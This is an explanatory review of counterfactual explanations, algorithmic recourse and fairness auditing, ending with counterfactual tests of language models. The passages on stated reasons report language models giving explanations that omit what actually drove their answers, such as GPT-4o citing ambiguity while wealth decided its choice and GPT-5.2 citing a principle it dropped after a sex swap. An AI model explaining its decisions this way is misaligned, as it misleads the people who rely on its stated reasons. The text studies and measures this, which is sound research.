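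The accuracy of these summaries varied widely. For a neural network, the recommended changes reversed the decision for 97 per cent of the people with unfavourable predictions in bail data and 78 per cent in German credit data. For a random forest, the figure for the credit data was only 40 per cent. Rawal and Lakkaraju sensibly recommend showing each rule's success rate next to it. They also report that AReS found easier changes than rival methods, but they used random numbers to simulate the difficulty of changing each feature, so this is no evidence of how hard the changes would be for real people.

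They also tested whether people could use the summaries to find a bias. They built a model that required members of one race to change twice as many features as other people, and recruited 21 participants. Of those who saw AReS summaries, 90 per cent noticed the bias, and most of them described it correctly. Ten others saw averages of individual recommendations from a method that approximates the model with linear models. Only two of them noticed the bias, and neither could describe it.

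In a follow-up with 36 people, 89 per cent of those using AReS noticed a bias in a neural network, compared with 44 per cent of those using the other method. For a logistic regression, both figures were 89 per cent. Linear approximations suit logistic regression well, so part of AReS's advantage in the other tests probably came from more accurate recommendations rather than the summary format. The groups were also small. Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that a summary can hide a bias, especially against groups with few members in the data, or show one that does not exist. They regard a suspicious result as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness.

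Researchers have since developed other tools for the same purpose. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes FACTS, which mines the data for frequent patterns to find groups with different counterfactuals. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) mentions a measure called "burden" and GLOBE-CE, which summarises counterfactuals across a population.

### Proxies

The simplest test for discrimination against an individual is to change only a protected attribute, such as race or sex, in the input. If the decision changes, the model uses the attribute. This flip test requires no causal knowledge, but it cannot detect discrimination through other features.

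Suppose that a lender's model reads only an applicant's postcode, which it converts into a district number, and approves people from district 5 upwards. For decades, landlords and banks kept members of one group out of the higher districts, and the effect persists:

district := 6 − 2A + U

Here A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. U stands for all other influences on where a person lives, and is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The model refuses an applicant from the group who lives in district 4. Changing A in her file does not change the decision, because the model does not use A. The flip test therefore detects no effect for her or for any other applicant.

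Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a test that lets the effects of the attribute follow. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair to a person with attribute a and other features x if, for every possible output y and every other value a′ of the attribute,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The left side gives the probabilities of the model's outputs for the person as she is, and the right side gives them for the same person, with the same background factors, after an intervention sets A to a′. The calculation uses abduction, action and prediction. For the applicant in district 4, abduction gives U = 4 − 6 + 2 = 0. Setting A to 0 then puts her in district 6, where the model would approve her. The model therefore fails the test, and the calculation shows that the postcode is the proxy.

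A counterfactually fair model can also fail the flip test. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that estimates risk from whether a car is red. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. A model that considers only the colour charges the group too much. In a simple linear version, a driver's liking for red is X = A + U, where A is race and U is both aggressiveness and the true risk. A model that predicts X − A recovers U exactly. It is counterfactually fair because changing A changes X by the same amount, which leaves the prediction unchanged. But if an auditor changes A from 0 to 1 and leaves X alone, the prediction falls by 1 and the model fails the flip test, even though removing A from the model would make it unfair.

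Unlike the flip test, counterfactual fairness requires an auditor to have a causal model of people's lives. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), a later defence of the idea, accepts that it inherits all the demands of causal modelling, and adds that choosing the protected attributes is a value judgement that no automatic procedure should make. Kusner and colleagues proved that a model is counterfactually fair if it uses nothing that the protected attribute affects, directly or indirectly, and an auditor with only a causal graph can still use this sufficient condition. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) illustrates how demanding this condition is with a male loan applicant, whose gender influences other features in his file.

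### Can one suppose that a person had a different race?

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, doubt that there is always an answer to what would have happened if a person had belonged to a different group. One of their examples is "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan". To judge whether this is true, one has to imagine Nora with a different race but otherwise the same. This assumes that a person's race can be changed while the rest of the person stays the same.

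Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that the main theories of race do not support the assumption that a person's race can be changed while everything else about her stays the same. Biological essentialists can accept it because they regard race as an inherited physical trait, but Kasirzadeh and Smart consider this theory scientifically outdated. Racial sceptics deny that races exist, so they see nothing to change. Social constructivists think that history and relations of power created racial categories, and it is unclear how one could change a person's place in those relations without changing anything else about her. Counterfactual fairness may therefore depend on the least credible of the three theories.

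Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and replied that experimenters can intervene on an aspect of race, such as how other people perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that we must say what race is before we can say what people perceive. This requirement seems too strong when a decision depends on a single visible cue. An experimenter can change the name on a CV and learn something about employers without a theory of race.

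The objection is also much weaker against the flip test. Whatever race is, a clerk can type a different value into Nora's file and see whether the model's decision changes. This shows only how the model behaves, whereas counterfactual fairness makes a claim about how Nora's life would have gone. In the postcode example, a constructivist could reject the equation itself. If exclusion from the better districts is part of what it means to belong to the group, it is not an effect of belonging, and no arrow should run from A to the district.

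Kasirzadeh and Smart ask developers who use counterfactuals about race to state which theory of race they have adopted and why, whom they consulted, what they hold fixed, and what they lose by treating race as a variable. They do not reject every use of these counterfactuals.

An auditor can avoid the supposition by comparing what happens to real groups. In the postcode example, the lender approves 80 per cent of other applicants but only 40 per cent of the group's members. The auditor can find this gap from records of decisions and group membership, without a causal model. Wachter and colleagues themselves thought that large-scale statistical analysis was probably the best tool for finding systematic bias, and doubted that explanations of individual decisions could help much. They cited a study in which relying mainly on features that people considered fair made algorithms less accurate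 and slightly more racist.

Approval rates are well suited to checking whether a bias exists, but they do not show which feature produces the gap or which refusals would otherwise have been approvals. Once the statistics suggest a bias, counterfactuals can help an auditor investigate both.

### Explanations from the company under audit

So far the auditor has received honest and complete answers. Hinns and colleagues imagine a lender that gives a true answer but withholds another. It tells a refused applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had identified as male. The lender's stated policy is to prefer explanations that change fewer features, so it should have given her the gender explanation.

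Researchers tested whether an auditor with a company's code could detect that the company was avoiding counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the company claimed to report the closest counterfactual by Euclidean distance, the auditor found discrepancies among the first ten cases. When it claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, the first ten cases were all consistent with the claim, and only a check of 100 cases exposed eight that were not. Many counterfactuals change the same number of features, so the company could choose among them without breaking its stated rule. This is a further reason to insist on a precise distance measure and a large sample.

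Even if every case is consistent with the stated rule, the auditor does not know what other methods and settings the company tried before choosing it. Random variation between runs of the search was often larger than the effect of the selection, and Hinns and colleagues consider detecting selection practically infeasible for someone who sees only the explanations. They recommend common standards and reproducible procedures over attempts to catch selection afterwards.

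*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) demonstrates that a developer can also build the model itself so that its counterfactuals conceal differences between groups. Reproducing the company's explanations would not reveal this to an auditor, because the stated method would produce the same explanations.

An auditor who can query the model can test whether a stated counterfactual is the nearest one. Yadav and colleagues suggest drawing random inputs that are closer to the person than the counterfactual is. If the model gives any of them a different decision from the person's, the claim is false, and the auditor can repeat the test within the smaller distance. Finding no such input is weaker evidence that the claim is true, because random draws can easily miss a small region. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes an audit in which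 the auditor chooses the queries and estimates differences between groups directly. It assumes that the owner may alter the model's answers to hide those differences.

No series of queries is enough if the company answers all of them from a model other than the one it uses for its decisions. Yadav and colleagues point out that an auditor could not detect this, and suggest that a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries. König and colleagues would give auditors full access. Either arrangement lets auditors choose their own cases, distances and methods instead of relying on a party with an interest in the result. Auditors would still need a sample of the company's real decisions to confirm that they are testing the model it uses.

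## Counterfactual tests of language models

Employers now use large language models to screen job applications, and a lender could use one to read loan applications. An auditor can test such a model much as they would test a model that takes tabular data, by changing the input and comparing the outputs. But when the input is text, it is harder to say exactly what has changed.

Suppose the loan applicant writes: "I'm Maria. I earn $75,000 a year and have $25,000 in the bank. My husband and I want to buy our first home." This letter has no fixed list of features, so one auditor might pick out her sex, salary and marriage, while another might add her politeness or her command of English. If the auditor changes "Maria" to "Mario", the applicant's apparent sexuality also changes, because the letter still mentions a husband. Changing "husband" to "wife" fixes that, but a longer letter might mention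 maternity leave, and deleting that mention would leave a gap in her employment.

It is also unclear how to measure the distance between two texts. Adding "not" can reverse a text's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and preserve it. Researchers usually count the edits or compare numerical representations of meaning. MACE can prove that no nearer counterfactual exists for tabular data, but neither measure allows such a proof for text, because nobody can check every possible text.

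### Changing only the name

The simplest edit changes only the applicant's name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) built pairs of candidate profiles with the same education, work history, age and gender, but gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They showed each profile to a model with a real job posting and asked it to answer in one word whether to call the candidate. Each of 14 models judged 24,024 pairs, with random sampling turned off.

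GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12 per cent of the total. Every model from 2024 or later either favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points, or had no significant gap.

The name can change individual decisions even when the average gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap, but every model from 2024 onwards gave the two candidates different answers in at least 547 pairs. The name decided the outcome in those pairs, and the reversals in the two directions largely cancelled out in GPT-5.4-mini's average. Some reversals may have had nothing to do with race, because two names differ in other ways. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), another study that swaps names on CVs, accordingly treats its race and gender labels as shorthand for signals in the names,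 not as facts about people.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on 60 Japanese CVs and found that they favoured women. Telling the models to be neutral about gender made no meaningful difference, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect, so the name was the main source of bias in those CVs. In other CVs, a model might infer gender from a women's college or a sports club. A name swap would miss this, just as the flip test misses proxies in tabular data.

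### Searching for an edit that flips the output

A name swap tests a suspicion that the auditor already has. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, instead searched for any small edit that would change a text classifier's output. (NLP is natural language processing.) Their method works as follows:

1. Hide the words that most influence the classifier's output, put the output label in front of the text, and train a second model, the editor, to restore the hidden words. The editor learns which wording goes with which label.
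2. To explain a particular output, hide its most influential words but put a different label in front. The editor fills the gaps in 15 ways, and the classifier scores each version.
3. Use a binary search to find a small share of hidden words that is enough to change the output. If no version succeeds, edit the best three again, for up to three rounds.

In one reading test, the classifier predicted from a letter that a family would travel by train. When the editor changed the meeting place in the letter from the train station to "your home on foot", the prediction changed to "on foot".

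MiCE changed the classifier's prediction for every film review in the test, editing 17.3 per cent of the words on average. It did the same for 99.2 per cent of newsgroup posts, editing 26.1 per cent of the words, and for 91.5 per cent of reading questions, editing 33.1 per cent. When the researchers skipped the editor's training, it still changed the prediction for 99.5 per cent of film reviews but edited 36 per cent of the words. The classifier was the same, so the size of an edit depends partly on how good the search is. Even at 17.3 per cent, a 200-word review would have about 35 changed words, and an auditor would have to undo them separately to find out which ones mattered.

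### Measuring the effect of a concept

An auditor may care less about particular words than about a concept, such as the quality of the food in a restaurant review. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, asked people to rewrite 2,299 real reviews as if one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different and everything else the same. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", and the overall rating falls from four stars to two. The benchmark has 15,089 texts. Five people checked each edit, and in 99 per cent of cases a majority agreed that it had made the intended change.

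The effect of a concept on a model's output for one review is then a subtraction:

effect = f(edited review) − f(original review)

Averaging over many pairs gives the concept's overall effect. For a classifier based on the language model BERT, changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars, while human ratings rose by 1.84. For service, the increases were 1.42 and 0.98 stars, so the classifier seems to have given service more weight than human readers did.

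Abraham and colleagues used these effects to test explanation methods, which had to estimate each effect without seeing the edited review. Most did worse than a simple baseline that compared the classifier's output for the original review with its output for another review that had the desired combination of aspects.

Human rewriting is expensive, and the rewriter can only guess what the diner would have written. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the edits instead. Their prompt specifies the concept to change and the confounders to hold fixed, which are other concepts that could distort the comparison. It can also list mediators, the concepts through which the change takes effect, and allow them to vary. These edits gave excellent estimates on CEBaB.

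They did much worse in a later test. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) created an artificial world with known structural equations, in which a candidate's gender affects education and work experience. GPT-4o turned each set of values into a CV. To produce a counterfactual, *LIBERTy* changed the gender, updated the other values using the equations, and had GPT-4o write the CV again with the same template and background story. The new CV is therefore a true structural counterfactual within that world.

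Across this and two similar datasets, the model-written edits gave the correct ranking of two changes' effects only 49 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. The best method, which used a similar existing text with the changed value, was right 74 per cent of the time. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they are good at imitating how people edit short texts, which is a different skill from working out what else would have changed.

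The two kinds of edit also answer different questions. In the CV data, changing gender moved GPT-4o's output probabilities by a total of 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the true outcome in the equations. The researchers think developers may have trained such models to respond less to demographic information. But the 0.21 change does not prove that GPT-4o uses gender itself, because education and experience changed too. An auditor would have to hold education and experience fixed to test whether it does.

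### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

Auditors could avoid searching for counterfactuals if a language model could identify what would have changed its answer. Researchers test this ability by prompting the model for a prediction, prompting it to edit the input so that it would have predicted something else, and then running it on the edited input.

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tests whether seven open models, of 7 to 70 billion parameters, can edit an input so that their own answer changes. When simply asked for an edit, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded 90 per cent of the time on hypothetical decisions about matters such as loans and medical treatment, compared with 33 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter one. On school mathematics problems, where the edit had to produce a specified new answer, no model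 exceeded 13 per cent. When the models had to pick out the key parts of each problem first and change only those, one Mistral model passed 70 per cent, but no other model exceeded 10 per cent. In one case, a model had to change a problem so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to its new problem was 22, and the model answered 26 when given that problem.

The edited input has to go into a fresh conversation. With the simpler request, that Mistral model's success rate on the mathematics problems was 0 per cent in a fresh conversation but 86 per cent when the earlier exchange was kept, presumably because the exchange contained the requested answer.

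These rates do not show whether the edits were larger than necessary. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this with tabular data in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. The tasks were to predict income, house prices and heart disease, and the models included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3. They wrote short descriptions of people or houses from two to four features and ran each model on every possible combination, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so they knew the true nearest counterfactual in every case. They measured distance as the average change across features, with each change expressed as a share of that feature's range, so the greatest possible distance is 1.

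| Result | Asked for any counterfactual | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that changed the income prediction, average of seven models | 97% | 36% |
| Average distance beyond the nearest counterfactual, o3's successful edits (income, houses, heart disease) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |
| Edits that were exactly the nearest counterfactual, all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |

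When not asked for small changes, the models mostly gave edits that would change the prediction but were uninformative. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 described the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46 per cent of cases, though such a house would obviously be expensive. When the models were asked for the smallest change, most of their edits were too small to change the prediction. An applicant who relied on one of these edits would wrongly believe that it would change the model's decision.

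Poor arithmetic does not explain these failures, since o3 always identified the closest of four options in a separate test. An unstable decision boundary does not explain them either, at least for the Llama model the researchers tested. When they reworded the income question 50 times, 91 per cent of the Llama model's failed edits failed with every wording. They also read 30 reasoning traces that a DeepSeek model wrote before answering. The model compared distances correctly but wrote as if some other model would make the prediction, and never addressed what it would predict itself. Instructing it to do so raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 per cent. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour in another conversation.

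Larger models may be better at finding edits that change their own output. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and pairs of sentences. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Asking the models to identify the key evidence before editing it made the edits smaller and closer to the words that people had marked as important. However, fewer of these edits changed the output, so an auditor who judged edits by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less reliable ones.

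### Comparing stated reasons with actual influences

People ask a model for its reasons more often than for a counterfactual, and editing the prompt can test those reasons too. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited skills, personality and age, but never sex. In one explanation after the swap, it now counted the older candidate's age as an advantage.

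To test this systematically, the researchers had a second model list the concepts in each question and write versions with one concept changed or removed. They collected 50 answers to each version from the model under test. The effect of a concept C in question x is

CE(x, C) = the average over new values c′ of D(P(Y | x with C = c′) ‖ P(Y | x))

where P is the distribution of the model's answers Y, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The researchers also measured how often the explanations cited each concept as a reason. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the two measures across the concepts in a question, so it is high when the model cites what actually influences it.

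On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The margins of error are too wide to rank the models. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined, and explained that what the men were doing was ambiguous. But the men's tasks had almost no effect on its answers (0.03), while their wealth, which it never cited, had a large effect (0.64). When the question did not mention their wealth, GPT-4o often picked the man who was asking for help.

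Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful answers. They may well be right, but the edits show only that the answer depends on the mention of wealth. GPT-4o might represent the stereotype internally but not apply it, or the phrase "low-income man" might simply make "undetermined" a more likely continuation. Both processes could produce the same answers to every edited question, so distinguishing them would require evidence from inside the model.

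A model may also use a piece of information even if removing it doesn't change the output. For example, if a CV gives both a candidate's age and her graduation year, removing either one may have no effect on a model that uses both. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated like this.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that changing one concept at a time misses how concepts combine. They used pairs of real cases that differed in up to two features, and asked whether a model's explanation of one case helped five other models predict its answer to the other. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

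gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30 per cent. Gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. A model's own explanations helped 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than those of other models that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack.

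This is compatible with the poor results for self-generated counterfactuals, because an explanation can correctly indicate that age matters without giving the age at which the answer changes. But between 6 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

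Someone who read only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt the principle. The explanation is a model output, and a model can write a fluent one without processing the altered case. Running that case shows what the model does with it, and usually takes little effort. Auditors can still use explanations to choose which edits to try, but they should also try edits that the explanations don't suggest. In the nursing example, an auditor who relied on the explanations would have tested age, skills and personality, but not sex.

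## What a recourse recommendation must meet

Unlike an audit explanation, a recourse recommendation is useful only if the person can act on it. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, built this requirement into the search itself. For a person with features x, their method finds the action a, a list of changes to those features, that solves

min cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

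Here f is the model, +1 means approval, and A(x) is the set of actions available to someone with features x. The cost of the action replaces the distance between inputs. The formula leaves out any effect of one feature on another.

Other criteria add constraints. Plausibility requires x + a to describe a case that could realistically occur. Sparsity limits how many features differ between x and x + a. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) treats all such constraints as penalties added to the cost, with an infinite penalty for any constraint that the recommendation must never violate.

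### How constraints remove options

Actionability depends on whether and how the person can change each feature. In their survey, Karimi and colleagues class a bank balance as actionable and a birthplace as immutable. They class a credit score as mutable but not actionable, because a person can change it only indirectly, such as by paying debts regularly. Some features can change in only one direction; for example, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. An action may also depend on an earlier one, as when a patient can have heart surgery only after medication has controlled her blood pressure.

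A hypothetical lender adds up points and approves anyone who has at least 20. A warehouse worker has 17, and any one of the changes in the table would give her enough points.

| Change | Points gained | Reason to exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Birth in the country where she is applying | 3 | Immutable |
| A credit score 30 points higher | 3 | She cannot set it directly |
| No earlier applications | 3 | The number of past applications can only grow |
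| One and a half fewer credit cards | 3 | Cards come in whole numbers |
| $60,000 more in savings | 3 | Hardly anyone on her pay has that much |
| One fewer credit card and $1,500 less debt | 3 | Two features change, if the limit is one |
| Two fewer credit cards | 4 | None |
| A guarantor for the loan | 3 | None |

Two options remain, and the choice between them depends on how hard each would be for her. Getting a guarantor is the easier option if her sister would sign, but impossible if she knows nobody who would.

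The savings row fails on plausibility. Karimi and colleagues distinguish plausibility from actionability with an example in which the United States refuses a visa to a Middle Eastern doctoral student but grants visas to students from other countries with similar records. The counterfactual with a different birthplace is plausible, but the student cannot act on it. Conversely, a person may be able to reach a combination of features so unusual that the model's answer there is unreliable. Developers enforce plausibility by keeping each feature within its valid range, by requiring the new profile to be likely given the data, or by keeping it close to a real or typical case.

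Sparsity is the least justified criterion for advice. Advice that changes fewer features is easier to read, but giving up two credit cards may be harder than giving up one and paying off a small debt. Ustun and colleagues point out that a person may make every listed change and still fail because she also changed a feature the list did not mention. They suggest telling her which other features must stay the same.

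### Percentile costs and credit data

Ustun and colleagues solve the problem by integer programming. For each feature, they list the values that the person could reach and the effort each would take. An immutable feature has only its present value. The solver chooses at most one new value per feature so that the model's weighted sum reaches the threshold with the least total effort. In their experiments, it took less than a tenth of a second either to find the action requiring the least effort or to prove that no action would reach the threshold, a proof that gradient search cannot give.

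To compare features with different units, they measured changes in percentiles of the population. One of their cost functions takes the largest percentile change in any feature, so a minimum cost of 0.25 means that every sufficient action moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles. Another gives the same percentile change a higher cost at higher percentiles. It divides the share of people above the person before the change by the share above them afterwards, then takes the natural logarithm. Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile has a cost of ln(0.50/0.45) ≈ 0.11, and moving from the 90th to the 95th has a cost of ln(0.10/0.05) ≈ 0.69.

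They also used the solver to produce a list, called a flipset, of the least demanding actions for different combinations of features. After each solution, they add a constraint that excludes the combination just used. In a set of credit card records, one person who was refused would have been approved with a latest payment of $790 instead of $0, or with a payment of $515 and one more month with a zero balance.

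Using those records of 30,000 people, the researchers trained several logistic regressions with increasingly strong penalties on the number of features. Stronger penalties hardly affected accuracy, but they removed actionable features, and some people lost all recourse. The median cost for those who still had it rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The researchers traced the lack of recourse to a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted, and suggested replacing it with one for recent defaults.

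Another test left everyone under 35 out of the training data. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.66 under the resulting model, compared with 0.14 under a model trained on all ages, although both models approved the same share of people. A developer who checked only accuracy on the training population could easily miss this difference.

The results depend on which actions the researchers allowed. They treated every feature except age and number of dependants as actionable, so the changes the solver listed for a typical 28-year-old to get credit included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none.

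### When no action is enough

Ustun and colleagues proved that a linear model offers recourse to everyone if it uses only actionable features and does not give everyone the same answer. If the features have no upper or lower limits, a single actionable feature is enough. This second guarantee can be meaningless in practice, because a person who would need another $1 million in the bank counts as having recourse. If the features have limits, a model with even one immutable feature may leave some people unable to change its decision.

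Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, give a small example with two yes-or-no features: whether a person has applied before and whether she is at least 60. Both can change only from no to yes. Of the 42 people with a yes for both, 27 defaulted and 15 repaid. In each of the other three groups, 25 people repaid and 10 to 12 defaulted. The most accurate model therefore refuses exactly those 42 people. They cannot move to another group, so their refusals are permanent, even for the 15 who would have repaid.

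"Prediction without Preclusion" uses the term "fixed prediction" for a decision that no available action can change, and "recourse verification" for checking for one. Its method first builds the person's reachable set, which contains every combination of features that her actions could produce. To build the set, it finds the smallest possible action, records the result, excludes that action and repeats until none are left. It then runs the model on each combination. If every combination leads to a refusal, she has no recourse. The method works with any type of model, and developers can reuse the same sets to compare several models. It can prove a lack of recourse only when features take a limited number of values, so the researchers divided continuous features into ranges.

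The table shows the share of refused people who had no recourse. XGBoost, like a random forest, combines many decision trees.

| Data | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit (HELOC) | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The only constraints imposed were indisputable ones, such as physical limits and fixed protected attributes. People face other obstacles too, so the true shares facing permanent refusal are probably higher. On the home equity data, XGBoost and the random forest were about equally accurate, so a lender could have spared many people a permanent refusal by choosing XGBoost.

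Simple constraints miss most of the people who have no recourse. On the home equity data, about 99 per cent of the people whom the logistic regression refused appeared to have recourse when features only had to take whole values and move in permitted directions. Only constraints that link features, such as the rule that two more years of account history also make a person two years older, revealed the other people without recourse. DiCE, the method for generating diverse counterfactuals, could not enforce such links. For the XGBoost model on the same data, it gave impossible advice to 42.1 per cent of refused people and found nothing for another 42.7 per cent, about half of whom did have recourse.

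A fixed refusal can also prevent a lender from discovering its own mistake. A lender observes repayment only on the loans it makes, so it never learns whether someone the model always refuses would have repaid. Fixed predictions can be useful in other settings, such as when a platform wants to keep blocking malicious content despite superficial changes.

### Whole groups without recourse

In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) check for recourse across whole regions of possible people, such as everyone of a given age and sex, because checking only the people in a data set does not show whether the next applicant will have recourse. They call a region confined if nobody in it has recourse, and responsive if everybody does.

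The ReVer method searches for the largest confined box, where a box is a region defined by a lowest and highest value for each feature. Proving that a box is confined means showing that no permitted action would get anyone in it approved. ReVer does this with Farkas' lemma, under which a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some non-negative multiples of them add up to a contradiction. For example, x ≤ 2 and −x ≤ −3 add up to 0 ≤ −1. Such a contradiction proves the result for everyone in the box without testing each person.

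Lawless and colleagues applied ReVer to logistic regressions on three data sets. Predictions were fixed for 22.2 per cent of the data points in the home equity credit data, 7.4 per cent in Give Me Some Credit and 55.3 per cent in the Twitter bot detection data. They divided the home equity data into 155 regions by immutable features. Checking only the people in the training data suggested that 91.6 per cent of the regions were responsive, but ReVer could certify only 54.2 per cent. In the rest, some possible people had recourse and others did not. On Give Me Some Credit, 18.3 per cent of 715 regions were entirely confined. Some of the people these regions cover may not exist, so the figures describe the model's rules rather than the number of applicants it will harm.

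ReVer does not need data about individuals, which is useful when a model is public but its records are confidential. Lawless and colleagues tested a Pennsylvania sentencing instrument that uses 37 features to predict reoffending and classes people with fewer than 5 points as low risk. They let every part of a person's criminal history change and fixed only age and gender. ReVer still found two groups that could never be classed as low risk, one of them men aged 21 to 25. This is strong evidence about the scoring rule, because even a man of that age with the best possible record would not be classed as low risk. However, ReVer handles only linear models, and a confined region with a complicated shape may take many boxes to describe.

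### What a change costs a particular person

Cost is the weakest part of the formulation, because nobody observes it directly. Beretta gives the example of a bank that tells two people to earn $700 more a month. One earns $8,000 and the other $1,200, but the usual distances treat the two raises as equal. Measuring changes in percentiles helps, but it still gives a change and its reversal the same cost, although spending $500 is usually much easier than saving it. Percentiles also depend on how common a value is, which can be a poor guide to effort. For example, opening a savings account may take only ten minutes but move a person past half the population.

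People can rarely put a number on such effort, but they can often say which of two changes is harder. Rawal and Lakkaraju proposed turning experts' comparisons into costs with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(feature i is harder to change than feature j) = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

and β is the cost of changing a feature. Suppose 80 per cent of experts say that income is harder to change than the number of bank accounts. The odds are 4 to 1, so the costs differ by ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If the odds that the number of accounts is harder to change than the loan period are 2 to 1, the model gives odds of 8 to 1 for income against the loan period, even if nobody compared them. In a later version, Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, proposed having users compare whole recommendations instead of single features.

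Cost estimates pooled from many people may still be wrong for any one of them. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) presents a method that questions the person directly. Each answer rules out the cost functions that conflict with it, and the method then looks for advice that suits those that remain. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) reports that a handful of such questions produced lower-cost advice that was more likely to work than advice from non-personalised methods. It also notes that the field still lacked evaluations with real users, which would require people who felt that a machine had treated them unfairly in a decision that mattered to them. In *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), annotators playing invented users found 60 per cent of the new method's recommendations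 reasonable, against 33 per cent for the method of Ustun and colleagues.

Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, argue that learning a cost function is not enough, because a person may be unable to change a feature that most people can change. Before generating any advice, they would ask each applicant which features she cannot change and how hard the others are to change. The first answer shrinks her set of permitted actions, and the second sets the weight of each remaining feature in her cost function.

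An experiment tested the effect on simulated loan applicants. Each applicant could change only a random selection of income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. The experiment compared an exact search, which was given the true causal equations and accepted only plausible results, with a neural network, which produced advice much faster and favored plausible results but did not require them.

| Features each person could change | Exact search: advice worked | Network: advice worked | Network: result was plausible |
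|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

As the options narrowed, the exact search more often found nothing, while the network kept producing recommendations that led to unlikely profiles. The plausibility test was strict. A new profile passed only if it was at least as likely as the old one, so a very typical applicant could fail by becoming slightly unusual. Dropping this requirement from the exact search raised validity, but validity still fell as the options narrowed.

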